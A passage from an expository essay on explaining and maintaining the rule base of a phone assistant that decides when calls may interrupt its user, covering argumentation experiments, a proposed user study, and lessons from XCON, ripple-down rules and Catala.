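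The participants may not have been mistaken. Some singers do have speech disorders, so the third argument only makes the second less likely, and a careful reader has reason to keep some doubt about the phone bill. Michael's language can't represent this doubt because it has no degrees of acceptance. Participants may also trust an argument less after seeing it attacked, even if the attack is then rebutted.

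If the assistant mentions a rule that it considered and rejected, the user may become less sure of a decision that the rules fully support. This is a reason to leave rejected rules out of an explanation until the user asks about them.

The other study used an argument defended by two replies that contradict each other. Cody does not fly, so Cody cannot escape by flying. Somebody objects that Cody is a bird. One reply is that Cody is a rabbit, and another is that Cody is a cat. The replies cannot both be right, but either would mean that Cody is not a bird. Preferred sets, the bolder method, accept that Cody cannot escape by flying, because this holds whichever reply is correct. The grounded method accepts neither reply, so it leaves the conclusion undecided.

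People's confidence recovered about as much in this case as with a single defender. Rahwan and colleagues count this as evidence for preferred sets over the grounded method. They note that the philosopher John Horty reached a different view of a closely related problem. Most of the people he showed his example to distrusted the conclusion, though he did not survey them formally.

The result counts somewhat against Michael's choice of the grounded method. Suppose the phone finds a concert ticket and a restaurant booking for the same Tuesday afternoon. It has rules that people at concerts are not at work and that people in restaurants are not at work, both with priority over r2. It also has rules that nobody can be in both places at once. The assistant cannot tell where the user is, so it abstains on whether the user is at work. Most users would probably say they are obviously not at work.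 Developers can avoid the problem by writing rules that conclude "not at work" directly from a ticket or a booking, since these two rules do not conflict.

Developers don't have to copy human reasoning, which is sometimes bad. But the assistant has more to explain when its conclusions differ from its user's, and experiments like these help developers find those cases in advance.

### What people say in an argument

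Machine coaching also depends on what users say in reply. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016) studied which arguments people choose during real discussions. In one experiment, summarised in the survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024), 144 people held 72 discussions using only 40 prepared arguments. Argumentation theory predicted their choices no better than chance. Machine learning did much better, and *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports 76% accuracy for people's top three choices.

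In a further experiment with 204 people in 102 discussions, software suggested what a participant might say next. Some suggestions came from a program that combined machine learning with a measure of relevance, and others were based on argumentation theory. People were more satisfied with the first kind and used it more often.

These findings are less of a problem for rule bases than they might seem, because argumentation theory determines which arguments stand up to criticism, and people can say something irrelevant or weak while still agreeing with the theory about which side is right. They are a bigger problem for Michael's learning theorem, which assumes that users answer the assistant's reasons with one of four objections. A real user may say whatever comes to mind, such as "but it was my sister!", and the assistant then has to work out whether this is a counterargument, a complaint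 or both.

Kakas, a computer scientist at the University of Cyprus, describes a pilot experiment with COGNICA, a system for reasoning with everyday conditional statements. Participants read three to five statements and answered questions about them. They then saw the system's answers, with explanations in words, pictures or both, and could reconsider. When participants had disagreed with the system, they changed their answer about half the time. Kakas also observed that participants reasoned more carefully as the experiment went on.

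The pilot measured persuasion rather than understanding. Participants saw the system's answer along with the explanation, so some may have changed their minds just because the computer's answer differed from theirs. An experiment could check this by showing one group the answers alone. It could also include wrong answers with plausible explanations, because people who understand an explanation should reject those more often. The wider programme Kakas describes includes a condition without explanations.

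Other researchers have tested whether a conversation works better than a single explanation. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) describes a study of 97 people, all with at least an undergraduate education. One group received a single explanation from a system called Roomie. The other could challenge Roomie's answers by choosing from four prepared questions, and could stop whenever they liked. Such a conversation is more like coaching than reading a text is, but participants did not have to think of their own counterarguments.

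*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023) used simulated humans instead of real participants. They differed in whether they contributed their own arguments and in how strongly they favoured their existing beliefs. Machines that chose arguments with a greedy strategy settled more disagreements than machines with a simpler one. Simulations help designers compare strategies without recruiting people, but the results depend on how closely the simulated humans resemble real ones.

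### When rules help and when they harm

Showing people the rules can make their performance worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game using rules that a program had learned. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different, so participants could not simply rely on their knowledge of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to occupy cells on a map of islands, and win by holding three cells on one island or three pieces of the same resource.

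Participants saw a position and chose between two moves. Some studied only examples, while others also received explanations in words and pictures that the program had generated from its rules. The experiment measured understanding by how well participants then did in new positions. An explanation is helpful if people do better with it than without it, and harmful if they do worse.

The program's rules use the idea of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In terms of noughts and crosses, they are:

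| Moves needed to win | The player should make a move that … |
|---|---|
| one | completes a line |
| two | leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none |
| three | leaves the player with one pair, so that after the opponent's reply the player can apply the rule for two moves |

The rule for three moves is much harder to use than the others, because a player has to imagine a move, the reply to it and then the effect of another rule. Without the idea of a pair, even the rule for two moves would require imagining every reply in turn.

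Ai and colleagues found that explanations significantly improved people's performance when the rules stayed within what they call a cognitive window. This window limits both how complex the rules are to state and how much a person has to keep in mind while applying them. When the rules exceeded these limits, people who studied the explanations did significantly worse than people who had taught themselves. This happened when the rules left too many possibilities to consider and offered no shortcuts such as pairs.

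For the phone, "at work" is a shortcut of this kind: it replaces a list of conditions about days, times and trips with a concept users already know. Someone predicting whether the phone will ring can often tell immediately whether "at work" applies. But if they have to check, they must remember r6 while reading r4, then r2, then r1. A chain therefore makes rules easier to read when its intermediate concepts are familiar, but harder when users have to trace those concepts through other rules.

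The game experiments do not show how many rules a phone user can handle. Players have to anticipate an opponent, which phone users do not, and the participants were learning to play well, not to supervise a machine. Some earlier developers of chess programs limited each concept to between five and nine rules, based on a well-known estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory, but this was a rule of thumb rather than a finding about readers. Tests with phone users would still need a comparison group that receives no explanations. If every participant in the game experiments had received an explanation, Ai and colleagues could not have discovered that some explanations did harm.

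In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) later tested whether the order in which people learn rules matters. They taught people with no programming background to put objects in order of weight using a balance. Participants learned to merge two sequences that were already in order and to sort a jumbled collection, which is easier for somebody who can merge. People who learned to merge first sorted better than those who learned to sort first. Some rediscovered an efficient method that programmers use, sorting small groups and then merging them. Explanations from machine-learned rules helped participants improve their strategies further.

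An assistant could apply this by introducing the rules about being at work before the rules about meetings, which depend on them. Ai and colleagues also cite several studies in which learners gained little from explanations without a concrete problem to apply them to. This supports Michael's idea of explaining rules alongside a particular call. A new user who has to read the whole list before the phone has done anything may remember little of it.

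The form of the explanation also matters. Researchers often draw arguments as graphs, with arrows for attacks, but Cerutti observes in *On natural language generation of formal argumentation* that people often need a lot of training to use such diagrams effectively. Cerutti expects ordinary language to work better, but describes the early studies of explaining formal arguments to people as inconclusive.

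### The missing study with human coaches

None of these experiments asked people to find a faulty rule or to write a correction:

| Experiment | What participants did | Closest of the four measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues | judged which of two speakers was right | predicting a decision, but without seeing any rules |
| Rahwan and colleagues | judged a conclusion after reading attacks and defences | predicting a decision, but without seeing any rules |
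| Rosenfeld and Kraus | chose their next argument and rated suggestions | feeling informed |
| Kakas | reconsidered their answers after an explanation | none, since it measured persuasion |
| Ai and colleagues, island game | chose moves in new positions | predicting a decision |
| Ai and colleagues, sorting | applied one skill after learning another | predicting a decision |

The study by Guid and colleagues is closer to coaching, because people revised their arguments in response to counterexamples, but it did not test whether a person could repair a rule base by talking to it.

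Machine coaching has been tested only with simulated coaches. In 2022 Markos and colleagues called a study with human participants the ultimate test but named three obstacles: most people aren't fluent in formal logic, nobody can inspect the policy in a coach's head, and people get tired or change their behaviour in long experiments. They hoped to run such a study eventually, perhaps pairing human coaches with simulated ones, but none seems to have appeared as of October 2026.

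The first obstacle is smaller than it was in 2022, because language models can now draft rules from ordinary sentences, though people still have to check the results.

The second obstacle affects more than scoring. Markos and colleagues point out that if a coach's advice is inconsistent, researchers cannot tell whether coaching failed, the language could not express what the coach meant, or the conversation did not suit the way people think. Researchers can avoid this by giving participants a written policy to teach, but the participants then no longer react as they naturally would, which is part of the third obstacle. A single experiment cannot easily overcome both obstacles, so it makes sense to run two.

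### A test for the phone assistant

In the first part of such a test, participants coach the assistant on behalf of Maria, a fictional phone owner, during a single online session. They read half a page about her and what she wants from her phone. The assistant has 20 rules, r1 to r7 and 13 others about meetings, texts, alarms and vibration. With only eight rules, participants could read the whole list in a minute, and the reasons for individual decisions would hardly matter.

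The team assigns participants at random to three groups, all of which can read the list of rules in English:

- The *reasons* group can ask why the phone did something, and the assistant answers one level at a time.
- The *decisions-only* group sees the same decisions without reasons. This is the main comparison group.
- The *empty-reasons* group receives a polite sentence that contains no information, such as "I chose the setting that suits this situation best."

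After watching the phone handle ten calls, everyone does the same tasks:

| Task | What participants do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | say whether the phone will ring normally, ring quietly or stay silent for 12 new calls | correct answers out of 12 (guessing gives 4 on average) |
| Find the fault | identify what caused four wrong decisions | correct answers out of 4 |
| Correct | type one piece of advice for each of the four | working corrections out of 4 |
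| Rate | say how well they understand the phone, from 1 to 7, before learning their scores | reported next to the other scores |

In at least half of the prediction calls, the rules should give an answer that common sense would not. Otherwise people could score well by relying on general knowledge, as the readers of the weather text did. Two examples of such calls are the office meeting at 7pm and a call from the spouse at 3am.

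The four faults should be of different kinds. On a public holiday, r1 is wrong. On a work trip abroad, r8 is missing. When the spouse calls while Maria is with the director, the rule about the director wrongly has priority. A rule that treats every calendar entry with several people as a meeting silences the phone during lunch with friends. For each fault, participants can select a rule or a priority, or answer that a rule is missing.

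To score the corrections, the team prepares 40 more calls and labels them according to Maria's wishes. The assistant makes each fault on five of these calls and handles the other 20 correctly. A correction works if it fixes the original call and at least four of the five calls with the same fault, and the assistant still handles all 20 of the others correctly.

In the example where Maria's sister calls on a public holiday, the phone stays silent because of a parents' association meeting at home. The advice "A public holiday is a day off" fixes this, because it overrides r1 and the other conclusions follow. "You may interrupt me when I'm at home" is worse advice, though it sounds just as sensible. The phone would ring quietly instead of normally, because the assistant would still conclude that Maria was at work. The new rule would also override r3, so anybody could wake her at night.

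A participant's correction can also fail because the language model mistranslates it into a rule. Two specialists should therefore translate each sentence by hand, without knowing which group it came from, and the team should score both the handwritten and the automatic rules. If the handwritten rule works and the automatic one doesn't, the error is in the model's translation rather than the participant's correction.

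The team should fix the pass mark before it collects any data. A participant passes with at least three working corrections out of four. With 82 people in each group, or 246 in total, the assistant passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- At least 66 of the 82 people in the reasons group pass.
- The share who pass is significantly higher than in the decisions-only group.
- The reasons group predicts at least as well, on average, as the decisions-only group.

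If 66 of 82 people pass (80%), the true share probably lies between about 71% and 88%. Groups of this size give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 60% and 80%. The 80% threshold is a judgement, as no existing study provides one. It seems reasonable for a phone, where someone whose first correction fails can try again the next day, but it would be much too low for a medical system. The condition about prediction guards against the harm that Ai and colleagues found.

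The ratings don't count towards the pass mark, but the team should still examine them. If the empty-reasons group feels as well informed as the reasons group, future tests of the assistant should not rely on questionnaires. If the decisions-only group does well, that would suggest a readable list is enough and detailed reasons add little.

In the second part, about 30 volunteers use the assistant on their own phones for four weeks and coach it in their own preferences for the first three. Coaching takes a few minutes a day, so fatigue should be less of a problem than in a long laboratory session. The team uses 40 calls from the fourth week to judge what the assistant has learned. Each volunteer sees the facts of these calls, but not the assistant's decisions, and says what the phone should have done. The volunteers judge the same calls again a week later.

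Comparing the two sets of answers shows how consistent each person is. If someone repeats their earlier answer on 36 of 40 calls, an assistant that matches their answers on 34 has little room to improve. Replaying the same calls with only the installed rules shows how much the coaching helped. If those rules alone match on 33 calls, three weeks of advice improved the result by only one call.

The team should also record how many corrections each person gave and how long they took. A volunteer who stops giving advice while the assistant still gets 15 of the 40 calls wrong has probably given up.

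## Keeping a growing rule base readable

A few weeks of coaching might add a dozen rules to a phone. A user who gave two corrections a week for ten years would add about a thousand. Even if each rule were a clear English sentence that fixed a real mistake, the user might still be unable to predict whether the phone will ring.

A reader can't tell what a rule does by reading it alone. Rule r4 silences calls in meetings at work only if no stronger rule lets the call through, so a reader has to know all the stronger rules too. If 500 rules permitted interruptions and 500 forbade them, there would be 250,000 conflicting pairs. In most rule bases, conflicts grow more slowly because the rules concern different things. A thousand rules spread evenly over 100 statements, with five for and five against each, form only 2,500 conflicting pairs. But chains of rules connect the statements, so changing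 a rule about being at work can still alter the volume.

Repeated corrections also put exceptions on top of exceptions. The phone may by now hold these four rules, from oldest to newest:

- If the user is at work and in a meeting, the assistant may not interrupt (r4).
- If the spouse calls, it may interrupt (r7).
- If the user is with the director, it may not interrupt.
- If the spouse calls twice within five minutes, it may interrupt.

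A reader can work back from the newest rule to the first one that applies. This is easy with four rules but tedious with forty, and a reader who misses a rule may rely on an exception that newer advice has overridden.

### Five measures of complexity

Markos and colleagues needed to describe the shape of the policies that their simulated coaches taught, so they defined five measures. They illustrated them with six one-step rules, which increase in priority from top to bottom:

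| Rule | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | a | output |
| R2 | a and b | not output |
| R3 | a and c | not output |
| R4 | x | output |
| R5 | x and y | not output |
| R6 | x, y and z | output |

A batch is a run of neighbouring rules with the same conclusion. Here R2 and R3 form one batch and each of the other rules forms its own, making five batches in total. A stack is a series of batches, each with more specific conditions than the one before. The first stack runs from R1 to R3. R4 starts a second stack because x is not more specific than the conditions in R2 and R3.

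| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | number of rules | 6 |
| Rule width | average number of conditions per rule | 11/6, or about 1.8 |
| Flip count | number of changes from one batch to the next | 4 |
| Batch size | average number of rules per batch | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| Stack depth | average number of batches per stack | 5/2 = 2.5 |

Policy size and rule width, the two measures a reader would notice first, had little effect on the simulated coaching. With the full-path coach, the learner was right on 97% of test contexts for large policies and 94% for small ones, and on 95% whether the rules were wide or narrow. This is weak evidence about human readers, because an algorithm doesn't lose its place in a long list. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of the five measures predicts how well people understand a policy.

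Stack depth can also understate how many exceptions are layered on one another. In the phone's four rules about interruptions, each rule after the first makes an exception to the one before it. Their stack depth is still 1, the lowest possible value, because none of them contains all the conditions of the rule before it. Their flip count of 3 reflects the exceptions better. None of the measures accounts for chains, because the policies in the experiment had none, so a phone would need another measure, such as the number of rules in its longest explanation.

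### XCON: 6,200 rules and half of them changing

The best-known warning about large rule bases comes from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer. Its customers chose from many components, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined incompatible ones. John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed XCON, a rule-based program that checked and completed each order, then worked out where its components should go in the cabinets.

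In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit describes R1's early years from inside DEC. Carnegie Mellon delivered about 750 rules in 1980. DEC's maintenance group was mostly engineers without AI expertise, and none of them knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over, and by then there were about 1,000 rules. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for this work. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

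*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. DEC's product knowledge had also become too complex for one person to maintain. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that the project divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise.

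A phone assistant's rules would not necessarily become as hard to maintain as XCON's. DEC's products changed constantly, whereas most people's views about who may interrupt them are fairly stable. XCON's rules also carried out steps in assembling a computer instead of giving reasons for or against a conclusion. But DEC's experience shows that a program can keep giving good answers while its maintainers lose their understanding of it, so counting mistakes is not enough to detect the problem.

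Wright and colleagues took a different approach at the telephone company AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast as DEC's. Their program, PROSE, kept its product knowledge mainly as descriptions of equipment, with simple rules for which parts were compatible. The software often flagged contradictions when developers compiled the knowledge base, and caught others during testing. Product experts, who could follow the formal descriptions with a little help, also attended code inspections and often corrected misunderstandings about how customers could order a product. Wright and colleagues credit this arrangement with making changes quick and consistent, but they give no figures for the time saved.

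### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules grew out of the difficulty of maintaining an earlier medical expert system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. The method confines each correction to the context that prompted it. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The program passes a case down a tree of rules. If a rule's conditions hold, the case moves on to that rule's exceptions. If they fail, it moves on to the next alternative.
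2. The last rule whose conditions held determines the conclusion.
3. If an expert disagrees, they select features of the case that justify a different conclusion. The program attaches the new rule at the point where the case left the tree.
4. The program stores the case with the new rule. If somebody later corrects that rule, they must choose a feature that distinguishes the new case from the stored one.

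The phone's rules about interruptions might look like this:

```
ring
|-- between midnight and 6am: stay silent
|     |-- the spouse calls: ring
|-- otherwise, at work and in a meeting: stay silent
|     |-- the spouse calls: ring
|-- otherwise, with the director: stay silent
```

The spouse appears twice because a correction about a meeting affects only the calls that the meeting rule silenced. The user would have to repeat the advice to let the spouse call at night, whereas in machine coaching r7 covered nights immediately.

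The director rule does less damage here. The user gave it after a client called during coffee, when it wasn't night and the user wasn't in a meeting, so the program attaches it below the night and meeting alternatives. The rule is therefore never applied to a call during a meeting at work, and the spouse can still get through then even if the director is present. Over coffee with the director, however, the phone would silence the spouse's calls until the user made another correction.

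Pathology laboratories have used the method for decades to add comments to test results. PEIRS, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, was in routine use from 1991 to about 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a doctor training in chemical pathology built its roughly 2,000 rules, all but about 200 of them while the system was in use. It commented on about 100 reports a day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because a new hospital information system could not exchange cases with it.

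Pacific Knowledge Systems then developed the method commercially. One customer's rule base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or just under two minutes per rule, which is consistent with the reported median of a minute or two. The largest rule base had about 16,000 rules. The company's own page, *About RippleDown*, mentions many with tens of thousands.

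Much of this evidence comes from the company or from people close to it, so it warrants some caution. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* discloses that Paul Compton, a leading researcher on the method, holds a small stake in the company. The figures also measure how quickly experts add rules, not how well they understand the whole collection. Pathologists don't need that understanding, because they already have a case in front of them and a reason to object to the comment on it. The method therefore keeps a large rule base easy to correct, but not necessarily easy to read.

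The approach also seems to suit some tasks better than others. A pathology comment is a fairly simple conclusion, whereas XCON had to design a whole configuration. Another company, Erudine, had analysts use ripple-down rules to reproduce the behaviour of old software. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* speculates that Erudine had difficulty when the required outputs were very complex, because the analysts had to construct them as well as choose the conditions.

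A program can also use the stored cases to warn its user when a new case has a value outside the range of earlier cases that followed the same path through the rules. Compton, Preston and colleagues tested such a program in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. If the phone had applied r7 only to daytime calls, it could use this technique to detect that a call at 3am was outside the earlier range and ask about it afterwards.

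### Law written as code

Legislation has the same layers of general rules and exceptions, and it has to stay readable for people who did not write it. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed for legislation. A programmer places the code for each article of a law directly below the article's text. A general rule can have a label, and each exception names the label of the rule it modifies.

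The program uses the general rule unless an exception applies, in which case it uses the exception. If two exceptions to the same rule apply and neither is an exception to the other, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing the newer one. A phone assistant could handle advice from different people the same way.

With some help from a programmer, a lawyer who can't program can use this layout to check whether the code contains every condition in the article, whether an exception modifies the right rule, and whether the programmer has filled a gap that the law leaves open. Lawyers will find it harder to judge from a single article how dozens of them combine, so they also need to work through example households or taxpayers. Merigoux and colleagues translated a section of American tax law and the French rules on family benefits, and found a bug in the official implementation of the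 benefits.

The phone's assistant could similarly keep the user's original sentence next to each formal rule. A reviewer needs both to find mistakes in how the assistant translated a request such as "Never interrupt me when I am with the director."

### An upkeep procedure

None of these systems offers a complete method for a personal assistant, but together they suggest a routine that software could mostly carry out, asking the user when it needs a decision:

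1. For each rule, record who gave it, when, in what words and after which decision.
2. Find the rules that never win, and retire the ones that serve no purpose.
3. Merge duplicates.
4. Turn a settled stack of exceptions into one rule with conditions.
5. Rerun the stored cases after each change.

The record comes first because the later steps depend on it. Before retiring a rule, the assistant has to know whom to ask. If the user changes jobs, the assistant can list everything the former employer contributed.

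Some rules can never take effect because a higher-priority rule always overrides them. Suppose the user said "you may interrupt me if my sister calls at lunchtime" and later "don't interrupt me when my sister calls". The second rule applies whenever the first does, and it has priority. A program can find such pairs by comparing the rules' conditions. It should archive the first rule rather than erase it, because that rule could take effect again if the user withdrew the second.

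Other rules *have not* won in the stored cases. Rule r8 may do nothing for a year if the user doesn't travel, but still be useful on the next trip. The assistant should ask before retiring such a rule, and leave emergency rules alone.

A rule can also regularly prevail over other rules without improving the outcome. In CAP Today's *In middleware, expert rules use marches on*, a supplier of laboratory software describes customers who want to switch off rules for repeating tests, because the second result is almost always the same as the first and the repetition can add ten minutes. The supplier says some experienced laboratories deliberately use fewer rules.

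Before a program removes one of two rules that seem to duplicate each other, it must check for opposing rules with priorities between theirs. If r7 lets the spouse through at any time, a rule that lets the spouse through on Fridays is redundant when it has lower priority than r7. But if the user gave r7 first, then the director rule and then the Friday rule, only the Friday rule lets the spouse through when the user is with the director on a Friday.

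In a large rule base, related rules may be far apart. *MVP-CA Methodology for the Expert System Advocate's Advisor (ESAA)*, a 1997 report from the US Federal Highway Administration, applies software that groups an expert system's rules in several ways to reveal their structure. That system was relatively small but badly organised, so size alone is a poor guide to when a rule base needs attention.

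Merging duplicate rules should not change any decision, so if rerunning the stored cases gives a different result, the merge was wrong. This check is simpler than rerunning the cases to question new advice, which is supposed to change some decisions. The program should compare its conclusions as well as its actions, because a phone rings both when the program abstains and when it concludes that the phone may interrupt.

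Laboratories also monitor their rules between changes. MLO's *Auto-verification rules* recommends regularly checking the share of test results that the software releases without human review, because a drop can be a sign that the rules have deteriorated. A phone could similarly track how often its user has to correct it.

### One merge, step by step

Suppose a user has built up this stack about meetings, with each rule having priority over the one above it:

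```
M1 :: at_work, in_meeting implies -may_interrupt
M2 :: at_work, in_meeting, spouse_calls implies may_interrupt
M3 :: at_work, in_meeting, spouse_calls, with_director
      implies -may_interrupt
```

M3 restores the decision that M1 would have made without M2. The program can therefore replace M2 and M3 with one rule that applies only when the director is absent:

```
M4 :: at_work, in_meeting, spouse_calls, -with_director
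      implies may_interrupt
```

M4 takes M2's place in the priority order. If the program treated M4 as new advice, it would also override any contrary rules the user had given since M2.

Outside meetings at work, none of these rules applies. During such meetings, the conclusions are:

| Who is calling | Is the director there? | Before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| somebody else | yes, no or unknown | may not interrupt (M1) | may not interrupt (M1) |
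| the spouse | no | may interrupt (M2) | may interrupt (M4) |
| the spouse | yes | may not interrupt (M3) | may not interrupt (M1) |
| the spouse | unknown | may interrupt (M2) | **may not interrupt (M1)** |

If the phone can always determine whether the director is there, the merge does not change its decisions. The merge reduces the stack from three rules to two and the number of flips from two to one, while the average rule width stays at three.

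The last row is the exception. In Michael's language, "not with the director" holds only if the assistant has established it, so M4 fails when the phone has no information. Developers could add a weak rule that the user is not with the director unless something shows otherwise. This would restore the original decision but bring the number of rules back to three, so it makes sense only if other rules can use the same assumption.

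The merge can also fail because of a rule outside the stack. Suppose the user said "you may interrupt me when I'm on call" after M1 but before M3. When the spouse calls during a meeting with the director, M3 overrides this rule and the phone stays silent. After the merge, only M1 supports silence, and the on-call rule has priority over M1, so the phone rings.

Stored cases might miss both problems if they contain no such calls. For a small group of rules, the program can try every combination of facts. The four conditions in the stack can each be true, false or unknown, which gives 81 combinations, and adding "on call" gives 243. With 20 conditions there are about 3.5 billion combinations, so the program would have to try only those that affect the merged rules or their rivals.

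Even a correct merge makes decisions harder to trace. Before the merge, if the spouse called while the director was present, the assistant cited M3, the user's own advice about the director. After it, the accepted argument contains only M1, so the assistant would explain that the user was at work and in a meeting. To give a more useful answer, the assistant has to find the rule that came closest to applying and report that M4 did not apply because the director was present.

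M4 also has two origins. If the spouse exception came from the user and the director exception from the employer, neither of them stated the merged rule. If the employer later withdraws its advice, somebody has to rewrite M4, whereas before the merge deleting M3 would have been enough. The archive should therefore link M4 to both original rules and to the calls that prompted them.

For a personal assistant, it may be better to merge rules only on the screen. The program would keep using M1, M2 and M3, but show the user one sentence: "In meetings at work, only your spouse's calls get through, and not when you are with the director." The user could open the sentence to see the three rules and who gave each one. The program would still have to check that the sentence matched the rules, including when the director's location was unknown, but a mistake in the sentence would not change which calls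 got through.
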